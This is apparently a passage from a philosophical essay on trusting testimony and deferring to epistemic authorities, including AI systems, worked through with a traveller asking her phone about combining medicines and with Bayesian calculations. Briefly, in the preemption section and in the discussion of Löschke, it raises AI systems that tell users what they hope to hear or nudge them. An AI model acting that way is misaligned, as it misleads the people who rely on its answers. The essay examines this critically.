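An offer to take the consequences does not by itself make a claim more likely to be true, either. If I offered to take the consequences of your believing a coin toss, the coin would be no more likely to come up right. This criticism seems correct. The traveller should value the pharmacist's willingness to answer for his advice if she wants compensation should the tablet make her ill. But it helps her predict whether the tablet will make her ill only because people tend to vouch for claims when they are confident, and confident people are somewhat more likely to be right. Schmitt accepts that an assurance is weak evidence in this sense. But then the assurance counts only as evidence, and a record of the claims that the pharmacist has vouched for already includes its effect.

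Moran's position is more qualified than the slogan that assurances are not evidence. As Schmitt reconstructs it, an assurance gives the hearer a reason, but whether that reason is any good depends on background conditions such as the speaker's sincerity and reliability. Moran allows that these conditions may be matters of evidence, but insists that they matter only once the hearer understands what the speaker is doing with his words. For example, someone who overhears "The rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain" has to know that the speaker is making a claim about the weather, and not practising elocution, before considering how much he knows about the subject.

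This leaves plenty of room for track records, and a defender of calibrated trust can use it.

### A reply for the calibrated hearer

The traveller can admit that she used the pharmacist's record and still deny that she treated him as a dial. Her argument would go like this:

1. Evidence that a speaker is reliable on a subject is different from evidence for a particular claim. Before the pharmacist answers, she can know everything about his record and have no idea whether her two medicines are safe together.
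2. His answer gives her a reason to believe that they are safe because she understands it as a claim that they are.
3. His record fixes how much weight that claim should get. It should get a lot if he is right nine times in ten, and much less if he is right six times in ten.
4. What fixes the weight of a reason need not be the reason. A driver believes that there is a deer on the road because she sees it, although how sure she should be depends on how well she sees at dusk.
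5. So her belief can rest on what the pharmacist told her, while its strength comes from his record.

Some writers on the assurance side already accept much of this. Faulkner says that a hearer can reason about whether to accept what a speaker says and then believe it on the speaker's authority. He adds that the hearer may have ample evidence for the claim and still base her belief on the speaker's assurance. Lawlor thinks a hearer may weigh a speaker's credibility both before and after accepting the speaker's offer of a reason. People do something similar when they look up a surgeon's results and then trust her to operate on them.

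A critic will probably attack premise 4. The traveller would stop believing the answer if she lost faith in the record, so the record seems to be part of her grounds and not just a way to measure how much to trust the speaker. She can concede this. Hinchman objects to a hearer who believes *solely* on evidence that the speaker is trustworthy, and the argument requires only that the telling also be part of the traveller's grounds.

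A customer's degree of confidence in what a pharmacist tells her doesn't show whether she trusts the pharmacist as a speaker. Two customers may both be 90% sure, but react differently when they learn that the pharmacist hadn't bothered to look anything up. One revises her estimate of how reliable pharmacists are, while the other goes back to the shop to complain that the pharmacist had told her it was true.

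### A thermometer, a reversed witness and an honest friend

A thermometer meets most of the premises. Someone who knows that it is accurate to half a degree still needs the reading to learn how warm it is today, and the accuracy determines how much weight the reading should get. So the distinction between evidence about a source and evidence from it, which seemed central to the argument, applies to instruments as well as speakers. Only premise 2 separates the two, because a thermometer makes no claim.

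Suppose a witness always says the opposite of the truth. He says that the door was locked, and a detective who knows his habit concludes that it was unlocked. She has understood his words as a claim and used his record correctly, but she has not believed him. So the argument needs another condition, that the listener believes what the speaker claimed.

Even believing something because a speaker said it isn't enough to count as believing *him*. Keren's *Trust and Belief* mentions a speaker who is systematically confused, but in such a way that a hearer can infer that what he says happens to be true. For example, a man giving directions might hold the map upside down and also mix up left and right. His mistakes cancel out, so a walker who knows about both will follow his directions. She believes what he says because he said it, but only by reasoning about his errors. To believe *him*, she would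 have to suppose that he says the turning is on the left because he has found out that it is. A calibrated hearer can meet this condition, but only if she takes the speaker's record as a sign of how often he finds out the truth and passes it on.

An honest friend can meet the condition and still be believed less on a subject he knows poorly. Suppose he is right 95% of the time about trains and 60% of the time about birds. He points at a distant shape and says it is a buzzard, and his companion gives this a credence of 0.6. It would be odd to say that she is treating him as a faulty gauge. She thinks he is telling her what he believes he saw, but she doubts his ability to identify birds, much as Hinchman's man doubted the watch. Her partial belief is about right given his record.

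The friend may also know his own weakness and say, "A buzzard, I think, but I'm hopeless with birds." Then she isn't discounting anything, because he has offered only a modest assurance and she accepts all of it. Schmitt points out that a half-hearted promise binds as firmly as an emphatic one, whereas a firmer assurance gives a better reason to believe, other things being equal. So when a hearer believes a speaker exactly as firmly as he says he is sure, she seems to be listening properly rather than insulting him.

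### What trust adds to belief

A person can believe a speaker without trusting her. Hieronymi describes a trickster who knows that his victim is trustworthy and believes what she says for that reason. He is right to believe it, but he would not feel betrayed if she let him down. Philosophers disagree about what more trust requires.

Hieronymi defends what she calls a purist's notion of trust, on which you trust someone to do something only to the extent that you "trustingly believe" she will do it. Suppose you agree to meet a friend for dinner, then hear that all her other friends are celebrating at her favourite restaurant that night. You doubt she will keep the appointment, but decide to go anyway. If she turns up and you tell her this, she may care more about your doubt than about your decision to go. Hieronymi would say that you entrusted your evening to her without fully trusting her.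 With testimony, you can't even do that. A friend who has been accused of something and says she is innocent wants you to believe her, and she won't be satisfied if you merely decide to act as if she were innocent.

Hieronymi's view supports calibrated trust in one respect, since she lets both trust and belief come in degrees, so 90% confidence can be a high degree of trust. She also denies that we have reason to trust someone just because doing so would be useful, kind or necessary. A traveller with a fever badly needs the pharmacist to be right, but her need gives her no reason to trust him more than his trustworthiness supports.

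But the belief also needs the right sort of basis. The hearer must think that the speaker answers for what he says, knows his subject and means well, and she must not use these facts as the trickster does. Hieronymi tentatively suggests that we rely on a trusted person's reasons somewhat as we rely on our own. I expect to be at a lecture at noon because I have decided to go, not because I have studied how often people like me turn up. Likewise, the traveller might think that the pharmacist knows she depends on his answer and will have taken care over it for that reason. A figure of nine in ten doesn't support this thought by itself, but it could if she also knew that he gets his answers right by looking things up and asking about other medicines.

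Faulkner draws a different distinction, between predictive and affective trust. I have predictive trust *that* you are at work if I expect it because you always come in early, whereas in affective trust I trust *you* to be at work. In affective trust, the hearer relies on the speaker and expects him to treat her reliance as a reason to tell the truth. She presumes that he will because she thinks well of him. Faulkner stresses that a presumption is not a belief and can survive a good deal of contrary evidence, as when the hero of a film stands by an accused friend though everything points to the friend's guilt.

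A calibrated hearer cannot let that presumption set her confidence. Suppose 60% of the people who protest their innocence in such circumstances are innocent. Someone who is certain that every one of them is innocent will be wrong in 40% of cases, however well she thinks of them. Wallbank and Reisner, in *Trust, Testimony, and Reasons for Belief*, turn this kind of worry into a dilemma: trust seems redundant if it rests on evidence, and irrelevant to what anyone should believe if it doesn't.

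Wallbank and Reisner give the example of a coffee taster who says she can judge by taste what percentage of the ground coffee has dissolved into a cup. Her claim is not evidence of her skill, but an instrument called a refractometer can help to check it. After enough correct judgments, we have good reason to believe her next one, and it isn't clear what trusting her would add to that reason. Wallbank and Reisner tentatively conclude that trust which does not rest on evidence can sometimes provide a further reason for belief. But if her figures are right 90% of the time and this further reason makes someone 95% sure of each one, that person is overconfident. Trust can give a calibrated hearer an expectation of the speaker, and a right to complain if the speaker doesn't meet it, but not extra confidence.

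### Checking up on someone you trust

Calibration also has to be kept up to date. Pharmacists get tired and companies change their AI systems, so a track record that was accurate last year may mislead people now. Somebody has to keep checking, and checking up on people is a classic sign of not trusting them.

Keren argues that to trust someone is to believe that she is trustworthy and therefore to see yourself as having reasons not to take precautions against her letting you down. A shop owner who leaves an employee alone with the till may be confident that he won't steal, but if she turns on the CCTV camera just in case, she does not trust him. Her motives matter too. If she films him only to make a training video, he can't complain of distrust, and if she is so nervous about him that she forgets to turn the camera on, she hasn't shown any trust.

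When someone relies on another person's word, the main precaution is to weigh other evidence. A speaker who says "take my word for it" invites the hearer to skip that precaution, so he cannot then scold her for not looking into the matter herself. (How far a hearer should set her own reasons aside when the speaker knows more is a separate dispute.) Keren also uses this point to explain why two doctors cannot knowingly base the same diagnosis on trust in each other. If Tim believes it because Tom does, and Tom because Tim does, neither belief rests on evidence about the patient. The problem does not arise if each doctor examines the patient before they compare notes.

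Keren thinks the belief that someone is trustworthy can rest on evidence such as a long record, so the traveller may check such a record before deciding to trust the pharmacist. The problem arises if she keeps collecting evidence after she has decided.

An obvious answer is to monitor the source over time instead of checking each claim. This seems to fit C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude. For Nguyen, we trust something when we rely on it without questioning whether it will do what we need, and we can trust a rope in this way as well as a person. A sensible climber inspects her rope before she sets off and doesn't question it again during the climb. Similarly, the traveller could take the pharmacist's word tonight and review his record next year.

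This works better for ropes than for people. The shop owner's camera monitors her employee over time and need not catch every sale, but it still shows that she doesn't trust him. Wallbank and Reisner describe someone who hires a private investigator to find out whether a business partner is skimming money from the firm. Hiring the investigator only once a year would do little to reassure the partner. Keren's account allows for degrees of trust, so checks that become rarer as the record lengthens can express growing, though not complete, trust.

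Hinchman thinks that trust doesn't require active checks, only a standing sensitivity to evidence of untrustworthiness. The hearer doesn't look for such evidence but would notice it and respond. This is often enough among neighbours, whose mistakes tend to come to light, but it fails for claims that the hearer cannot check. If a source's accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, a user who can't verify any of its answers won't notice, however alert she is. A tester who checks 200 answers should find about 40 errors, up from about 20.

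It is better to divide the work. An inspector routinely samples every pharmacist's advice, and the customer takes her own pharmacist's word without spying on him. He has little reason to feel insulted, because every pharmacist is checked. Her trust is calibrated because somebody else does the checking. If the inspectors also took pharmacists at their word, everyone would be in the same position as Tim and Tom.

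She then has to trust the inspectors. Annalisa Coliva's idea of hinge trust differs from accounts that start from records. The name comes from Wittgenstein, who compared some of our certainties to the hinges of a door, which have to stay put for the door to turn. On a view of this kind, basic trust in other people comes before their track records, because nobody could compile or read a track record without it. Calibration can then adjust how far someone trusts a particular pharmacist or system, but it cannot supply all the trust she needs. This counts in favour of Reid's default, at least between people.

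### If nobody takes responsibility for the answer

Philosophers dispute whether AI systems can make assertions, let alone take responsibility for them. If they can't, the phone's answer about the medicines carries no assurance from the system. In that case, if Moran is right that the special reason comes from assurance, the answer cannot give the traveller that reason.

She may not have lost much. Schmitt discusses a case of Jennifer Lackey's in which Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair, and Earl overhears unnoticed. Ben has given Earl no assurance, but Earl knows as much as Kate does about Ben's reliability and seems to have just as good a reason to believe the story. Ross and Hinchman reply that only Kate would be entitled to resent Ben in the special way that comes from accepting someone's word. Schmitt thinks they can defend that difference, but that it has no bearing on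 whether the story is true.

Like Earl, the traveller has good information about a source that has given her no assurance. Moran would point out that Earl benefits from an assurance Ben gave to somebody, whereas the phone's answer may carry no assurance to anyone. That difference is real, but it does not weaken the support that a good record gives.

Most of the calibrated hearer's argument also survives. The system's record still differs from evidence about these two medicines, and it still fixes the weight of the answer. If the words on the screen have their ordinary meaning, the traveller can still believe what they state, though not on the ground that someone has told her. Whether she can call it trust depends on the account:

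| Account of trust | What it takes to trust an answer | Can she trust a system that cannot take responsibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Hinchman | Accepting a speaker's invitation to take her word | No, because nobody has invited her |
| Hieronymi | Believing it because the speaker is responsible, competent and well-meaning | No |
| Faulkner, affective | Expecting the speaker to be moved by one's reliance | No |
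| Faulkner, predictive | Relying on the answer and believing that it will prove right | Yes |
| Keren | Seeing reasons not to take precautions, because the source is trustworthy | Only if competence is enough without goodwill |
| Nguyen | Relying on the source without questioning it | Yes |

The thermometer objection is also weaker here, because it rested partly on the idea that people deserve better than to be read like gauges. If there is nobody to slight, the traveller can ask the phone the same question six times, compare its answers with another system's and look up its latest test results without being rude or disloyal. The tension between monitoring and trust also largely disappears. It remains only on Nguyen's account, where a user who keeps questioning the system isn't trusting it, and in that case she may be better off not trusting it.

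The company that provides the system can take responsibility, and the traveller could trust the company in the full sense. If it assures her that the system gets nine in ten questions about medicines right, and this is false, she can justly feel betrayed. But if the claim is true and tonight's answer about the tablet is one of the wrong ones, the company has kept its word, because it vouched for the system's overall record and not for that answer.

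Someone could therefore accept everything the objectors say about trust and conclude that calibrated deference is the rational attitude wherever trust is inappropriate. This seems right about how strongly to believe a claim. But it leaves her with no one who owed her care in giving this particular answer, and a patient who asks about something more intimate than a fever may miss that more than the traveller does.

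Löschke argues in *Credible LLMs* (2025) that an adviser needs to be more than reliable, since advice is supposed to give people reasons. He thinks AI systems should be credible as well as trustworthy. They have no goodwill, because they don't care about anything, but he allows that alignment with ethical values can make them trustworthy instead. A trustworthy adviser considers everything that matters for the good of the person she advises. A credible one knows her field, is truthful about it, and leaves the decision to the person who asked. On the phone, the credible answer might be that there is no known interaction at the usual doses, and that the evidence for people with kidney disease is poor.

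Truthfulness normally involves caring about the truth, so Löschke has to explain what it could mean for a language model. He requires that the system not nudge people towards a particular course of action, tell them what they want to hear, or pretend to expertise it lacks. These requirements go beyond accuracy, because a system could nudge people by choosing which true statements to make. They also describe behaviour, so testers can check whether a system meets them without deciding whether it has motives. But a truthful pharmacist's concern for the truth also gives us some reason to expect the same honesty when nobody can catch him out, and passing these tests does not by itself give us that reason to trust a system.

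## Philosophical arguments on how far to defer to a source that knows more

The traveller may already suspect that the two medicines are unsafe together, because her aunt once took both at once and felt dizzy all evening. She then gets the answer on her phone that they are safe, and she has good reason to think that the system is a better source on medicines than she is. She could drop her suspicion altogether or let it lower her confidence in the answer.

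Philosophers treat this as a question about epistemic authority, meaning authority over what to believe. In *Epistemic Authority*, an overview of the debate, Jäger (2022) describes a recognised authority for a person as someone she correctly believes to be much better placed than she is to find the truth on a subject. A friend who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time, because the gap is too small. An authority need not be an expert. For example, a grandmother who knows little about fish can still be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe.

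### Preemption and the track-record argument

Linda Zagzebski, whose 2012 book shaped much of the current debate, holds that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on the question. She took this idea, known as preemption, from Joseph Raz, who developed it for political authority. A driver who stops at a red light doesn't weigh the signal against her own view of whether the road is clear. Similarly, the traveller would not weigh the phone's answer against her aunt's bad evening. She could still remember the evening, but she would no longer base her belief on it.

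The main argument for preemption is about track records. If I always follow an authority, Raz wrote, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". If I sometimes go by my own judgment instead, I bring back some of my own mistakes.

Suppose an authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a layperson 70%, and that whether one of them is right has no bearing on whether the other is. Over 100 questions, we should expect these results:

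| | Layperson right | Layperson wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Authority right | 63 (they agree) | 27 (they differ) |
| Authority wrong | 7 (they differ) | 3 (they agree) |

They disagree on 34 questions. If the layperson always follows the authority, she gets 90 right. If she overrides the authority in a random half of the disagreements, she gets the 63 that both got right and half of the 34 disputed ones, for a total of 80.

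She could do better than 90 only by picking out the 7 disagreements in which she is right. Jennifer Lackey has suggested that a layperson might follow the authority except when she is sure that the authority is wrong. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, answers with Thomas Grundmann's point that laypeople are often certain of things that are false. In the example, suppose she feels sure in 5 of the 34 disagreements. She has to be right in at least 3 of those 5 to gain anything, although she is right in only about one in five disagreements overall.

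### What a person's own view can still add

Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Christoph Jäger all reject preemption as a general rule. On the total evidence view, an authority's verdict is one strong reason to weigh with all the others. When the layperson and the authority in the table agree, the authority is right in 63 cases out of 66, so the layperson's credence in their answer should be about 0.95. When they differ, the authority is right in 27 cases out of 34, so her credence in the authority's answer should be about 0.79. Her own view should therefore change how confident she is, but never which answer she accepts.

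A strict preemptionist ignores her own view and gives every answer a probability of 0.9. She is calibrated, since 90 of the 100 answers are true, but like the man who gave every claim 0.7, she has no resolution. If a mistake is harmful enough that she should act only on answers she believes at 0.93 or more, she never acts. Someone who weighs both opinions acts on the 66 answers where the two agree, and 3 of those are wrong.

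Preemption also faces a problem when an authority agrees with what someone already believes. Suppose a nurse has good reasons to think that two medicines are safe together, and a pharmacologist then tells her that they are. Preemption requires her to stop basing her belief on her own reasons just when an authority has confirmed her conclusion. Jäger made this objection in an earlier article, *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). In *Epistemic Authority: Preemption or Proper Basing?* (2017), Dormandy argues that someone who has reasons for a belief but doesn't use them loses justification for holding it.

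People may also want more from an authority than a correct answer. Jäger points out that good teachers usually want pupils to see where their own reasons go wrong, rather than discard them and copy the teacher's conclusion. A pharmacist who heard about the aunt might explain that the aunt's dizziness probably had another cause, and the traveller would then understand why her suspicion was weak. The traveller can also ask the phone about it, which is a good reason to keep the aunt in mind.

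### How a preemptionist can reply

The figures of 0.95 and 0.79 depend on the two people's errors being independent. A preemptionist can say that such errors are rarely independent, because an authority has usually considered the layperson's reasons already.

Suppose the success rates are still 90% and 70%, but the layperson agrees with the authority 75% of the time, whether the authority is right or wrong. She is still right on 70 questions out of 100, of which the authority is also right on 67.5 and wrong on 2.5. But her agreement is no longer evidence of whether the authority is right. Her credence in the authority's answer should therefore be 0.9 whether or not she agrees with it, as preemption requires.

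This example also shows a gap in an argument by Dormandy. As Jäger reports it, Dormandy argues that an authority's belief and a further reason of one's own support a claim better than the authority's belief alone, if the two reasons are consistent, logically independent and don't make each other less likely. The 75% case can meet all these conditions, yet the layperson's own reason adds nothing. Preemptionists charge that their critics count the same reason twice. Jäger doubts that they can substantiate this charge, but it seems right when the authority has already given the layperson's reason its proper weight.

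A layperson may also misjudge how good she is. If she is right 70% of the time but thinks she is right 95% of the time, her estimate will lead her to override the authority in every disagreement, and she will be right only 70% of the time. A preemptionist can therefore recommend the simpler rule because people are less likely to misapply it.

Jan Constantin and Grundmann defend a more flexible version, which Hexsel limits to cases where a true layperson faces a true expert. On this view, the layperson should adopt the expert's credence and set aside her own evidence on the subject, unless she has reason to think the expert overlooked it. The argument is that giving her own evidence any weight would move her away from a credence she has reason to think is more accurate than hers.

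The argument omits the fact that a combination of two opinions can be more accurate than either one. In the original example, the average squared error (a standard score, where lower is better) is 0.090 for someone who always says 0.9 and about 0.084 for someone who says 0.95 or 0.79 as appropriate. This gain is small and has to be weighed against the risk of combining the opinions badly. If someone's own guesses are no better than a coin toss, both methods give 0.9 every time, so the choice between them hardly matters when the traveller knows nothing about the subject.

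Lackey's more disturbing objection concerns experts who abuse their position, such as a doctor who assures a patient that an assault is a standard procedure. Hexsel replies that the rule applies only when the patient knows what the doctor really believes, which a lie does not reveal. A similar problem can arise without a lie if an AI system tends to say what its user hopes to hear. Its answer may then only repeat the user's own opinion, leaving her with no independent verdict to defer to.

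Keren supports preemption in a different way, arguing that a hearer who fully trusts a speaker won't take the precaution of weighing other evidence. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, and that Keren's argument doesn't establish when complete trust is rational.

### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Zagzebski wrote about what an authority believes, and an AI system may have no beliefs. McMyler, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, notes that Zagzebski's first cases are about trusting another person's way of forming beliefs more than one's own, not about testimony. But according to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski allows an authority to be an object or even a strategy, so a machine could be one.

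Rico Hauswald has made the fullest case that AI systems can be epistemic authorities. On his account, a source is an authority because it is better placed to provide reliable knowledge, so it doesn't need beliefs or an intention to communicate. Lange (2025) builds on this in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He observes that some AI systems already give the kind of advice people get from experts, and that in certain areas they make fewer errors than experts do. Some can detect patterns in data that no human could find, which puts the user in much the same position as a layperson facing a specialist. Users often can't follow how the systems reach their answers, just as patients can't always follow their doctors' reasoning.

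Lange is inclined to reject any theory that says an authority must have beliefs, because AI systems so plainly seem to be authorities already. This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks AI systems only seem to be authorities.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the abilities and character of the knower. They hold that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. But if a person properly makes such a system part of her own thinking, the two can form a hybrid agent that is both an expert and an authority. They think any duty to rely on superior knowledge concerns this hybrid and not the system alone. Like Greco's extended agent, this suits the traveller less than it suits a doctor who knows the system well.

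The two sides partly answer different questions. The track-record argument depends only on accuracy, so it applies even to a source that understands nothing. If an authority need not be an expert, a system could be an authority for the traveller even if Ferrario and colleagues are right about expertise. But understanding may still matter to her, because a pharmacist who knows why two medicines are safe together can notice when a patient is an exception. A track record doesn't show whether a system can do that unless the tests included exceptions.

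### What the MAI-DxO study shows about superiority

In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, which the company presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system and human physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before naming a diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results. On 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, the system named the expected diagnosis in 83%. Physicians did so in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

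A gap of 47 percentage points on the hard cases is far larger than the one between our authority and layperson. Even so, a physician's opinion might add something. Suppose that the errors of the system and a physician are independent, and that they never give the same wrong diagnosis. They would then agree in about 30% of the hard cases and always be right when they did. In the rest, the system would be right about 76% of the time, the physician 9%, and neither of them 15%. So a doctor who disagreed with the system should usually accept its diagnosis, but a doctor who agreed with it could be much surer than 83%. (A case that is hard for one is probably hard for the other, so in practice agreement would mean less than this.)

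The study supports deferring to the system only on naming a diagnosis. Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, and the simulations did not measure treatment quality or patient outcomes. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes the comparison group as general physicians. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has not given a start date.

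Even within diagnosis, a model that is good at one task may not be good at another. In a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, reported in HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), large language models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

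If the traveller had MAI-DxO on her phone, she would have good reason to prefer its opinion about the cause of her fever to her own. If it outperforms physicians, and physicians outperform her, it outperforms her too. She would have much less reason to defer to it about combining medicines, which the study did not test. And if her phone runs an ordinary chatbot, she can't assume it is as accurate as MAI-DxO. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a paper on an earlier version, describes MAI-DxO as a system that coordinates existing language models, and reports that it raised their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

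### Lange's objections and his four conditions

Lange accepts that AI systems can be authorities, but he rejects preemption for them because he thinks AI strengthens three familiar objections to it. One is that authorities overlook things. Users who can't see how a system reasons, but know it is usually right, may assume it has already considered whatever they know. Lange thinks they are less likely to make this mistake with a human expert, whose fallibility is easier to detect.

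Lange also discusses Lackey's worry that people raised in irrational communities learn to trust the wrong authorities and then cannot correct themselves. AI systems can shape what their users see, and he says that they do not show hesitation, self-doubt or reasoning that users could inspect. That description fits an image classifier better than a chatbot, which can express doubt and give reasons when asked, though the user still has to find out whether these mean anything.

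His remaining objection is that a person who preempts gives up her own grounds and may get only an output without reasons in return. A doctor who drops her own reasoning for an opaque diagnosis can no longer say what supports it. This loss matters more for the doctor than for the traveller, whose only evidence is that one aunt felt dizzy.

Lange proposes that users defer to an artificial authority by default, but withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions:

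1. The claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
4. The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange calls this a total evidence view, but under the rule a user defers whenever none of the conditions holds. In the 90/70 example, a layperson with no special information would follow the authority, and the rule would give her no reason to lower her confidence to 0.79 when she disagreed. In practice this is close to Constantin and Grundmann's version of preemption, which also lets a person use evidence that the authority missed. Lange's conditions therefore matter whichever view is right, as long as people can tell when the conditions hold.

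The traveller will find the domain condition hard to apply by herself, because nothing on her screen shows which kinds of question have been tested. If someone has published results for combinations of medicines, she can look for them in advance, but she then depends on the testers. Even good results may not cover people with kidney disease, and she might not notice the gap.

Evidence of recurring errors is even harder for one person to collect. If the system wrongly approves a certain combination every time, she sees only one confident answer. She can therefore apply the condition only if a tester has told her about the pattern.

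She can look for a conflicting authority in a minute by asking another AI system the same question. Suppose both systems are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 18 of every 100 yes-or-no questions, and each will be right on half of those. A disagreement should therefore lower her confidence in the first answer from 90% to 50%, and it then makes sense to withhold belief. Agreement should reassure her less than the same arithmetic suggests, because two systems that learned from similar text may share a mistake. She also has to judge whether the other source is about as reliable as the first. Her aunt would not be, and neither would a lone physician on the hardest diagnostic cases, if the *Science* results hold outside the simulation.

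The last condition fits her case best. She can't check the pharmacology, but she knows more than the system does about her own body and what she has taken today. She may have accidentally taken a double dose this morning, or have an old kidney problem she never mentioned. Lange suggests that a user in this position can give the system the new information and ask it to reconsider, which is often better than trying to work out the effect herself.

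People seeking expert advice have to recognise that a fact matters before they think to mention it. Few would think to tell a pharmacist that they drink grapefruit juice, which interferes with some medicines. A pharmacist makes up for this by asking questions before answering, and an AI system can do the same.

Lange concluded in 2025 that few systems would easily qualify as authorities under his account. He requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability, and a way for users to detect when one of the conditions applies. The nearest examples he found were narrow medical imaging systems that had gone through rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question odd results. Those clinicians can look at the scan themselves, while the traveller has only the answer and whatever she can learn about its source.

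## Probability models of how strongly to believe a report

A good source should make the traveller more confident in its answer, but her new confidence also depends on how confident she was before. Her aunt's dizzy evening has made her doubtful, so suppose her credence that her two medicines are safe together is only 0.3. Her phone then answers that they are safe. Probability theory gives an exact rule for calculating her new credence if she can put numbers on a few other things.

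### Bayes' rule for a report

Let C be the claim that the medicines are safe, and R the report that they are. P(C | R) is the probability of the claim given the report. By Bayes' rule,

P(C | R) = P(R | C) × P(C) / P(R)

and likewise, for the possibility that the claim is false,

P(not C | R) = P(R | not C) × P(not C) / P(R).

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(R) and leaves a rule about odds:

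P(C | R) / P(not C | R) = P(C) / P(not C) × P(R | C) / P(R | not C).

The left side is the odds on the claim after the report, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose the system affirms true claims of this kind with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 9, so the traveller's odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7, which is a credence of 27/34, or about 0.79. Counting cases gives the same result. In 1,000 cases like hers, the medicines are safe in 300 and unsafe in 700. The system answers "safe" in 270 of the safe cases and 70 of the unsafe ones, so 270 of its 340 "safe" answers are right, or about 79%.

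Now suppose the phone tells her that a common kitchen herb will end her fever within the hour, a claim she had given a probability of 0.01. The same likelihood ratio raises that probability only to 0.08. Out of 1,000 equally unlikely claims, 10 are true and the system affirms 9 of them, but it also affirms 99 of the 990 false ones. The system is right about 900 of the 1,000 claims, but 99 of the 108 it affirms are false.

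### Why "90% reliable" settles nothing alone

People often rightly believe improbable reports, even from sources that are sometimes wrong. Laplace's *De la probabilité des témoignages* (1820) sets two problems that show when such a report should be believed and when it should not. In both, someone draws from an urn and a witness announces the result. Suppose the witness is right 90% of the time.

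One urn holds 99 black balls and one white ball, and a witness says that the ball drawn from it is white. As in the herb example, the prior is 0.01 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so the credence that the ball is white should be about 0.08.

The other urn holds tickets numbered from 1 to 100, and the witness announces number 37. The prior is again 0.01. But if another number was drawn, the witness must have made a mistake (probability 0.1) and picked 37 from the 99 possible wrong numbers. The probability of this report if it is false is therefore 0.1/99, and the likelihood ratio is 891. Odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 1, so the credence should be 0.9.

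McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, distinguishes things that are improbable only because they are specific, such as the ticket, from things that are improbable by type. If she tells us that she met a neighbour called June walking a collie called Daisy, the details are improbable, but so are those of any other walk. If she says Daisy was an elephant, we have a reason to doubt her. Asking an AI system what year a bridge opened is like drawing a ticket, while asking whether the herb cures fevers is like drawing a ball.

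The 0.9 for the ticket depends on the errors being scattered, and language models' errors often aren't. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Suppose that 87% of one system's errors on a question with 100 equally likely answers fell on a single tempting answer. The right credence would be about 0.09 if the system gave that answer and about 0.98 if it gave any other. A user who doesn't know which answer is tempting can't tell which figure to use.

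A source can also have a high overall success rate and provide no information. If 90% of the medicine pairs in a test are safe, a system that answers "safe" every time is right 90% of the time. Because it gives the same answer whether or not the pair is safe, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the traveller's probability should stay at 0.3.

So she should not always be 90% confident just because she knows that nine in ten of the system's answers are right. That record already reflects the prior probability of the claims in the test. If her question is typical of them and she knows nothing else about it, 0.9 is the right credence. If she has information of her own, she first has to remove the test's prior. She does this by dividing the odds that the system's answer was right by the odds that a typical claim in the test was true, which gives the likelihood ratio. Suppose nine in ten "safe" answers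 were right, which is odds of 9 to 1. The likelihood ratio was 9 if half the pairs in the test were safe, but only 1 if nine in ten were.

### A source that may only be guessing

So far the traveller has known the system's error rates. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model someone who isn't sure whether a source is reliable. They assume the source is fully reliable with probability *r*. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability *a* whether or not the claim is true.

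Suppose the source is reliable with probability *r* = 0.8, and an unreliable source, which answers at random, gives a positive report with probability *a* = 0.5. A true claim then gets a positive report with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A false claim gets one with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, because only an unreliable source would report it as true. These probabilities are the same as before, so a prior of 0.3 again rises to 0.79.

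The model also shows how the report should change her trust in the source. The total probability of a "safe" answer is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. A reliable source gives this answer only if the medicines are safe, and the probability that the source is reliable and the medicines are safe is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The probability that the source is reliable is therefore now 0.24/0.34, or 0.71, down from 0.8. Because the report surprised her, she should trust the source less, even though she should also believe the claim more than she did before.

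The claim about the herb would lower her trust in the source from 0.8 to 0.07. A claim to which she already gave a probability of 0.9 would raise it to 0.88. This reasoning is correct, but its results are only as good as her prior. If her aunt's dizziness had nothing to do with the medicines, the traveller has lowered her trust in a source for telling her the truth. Someone with many false opinions who reasons this way will come to trust the sources that share them.

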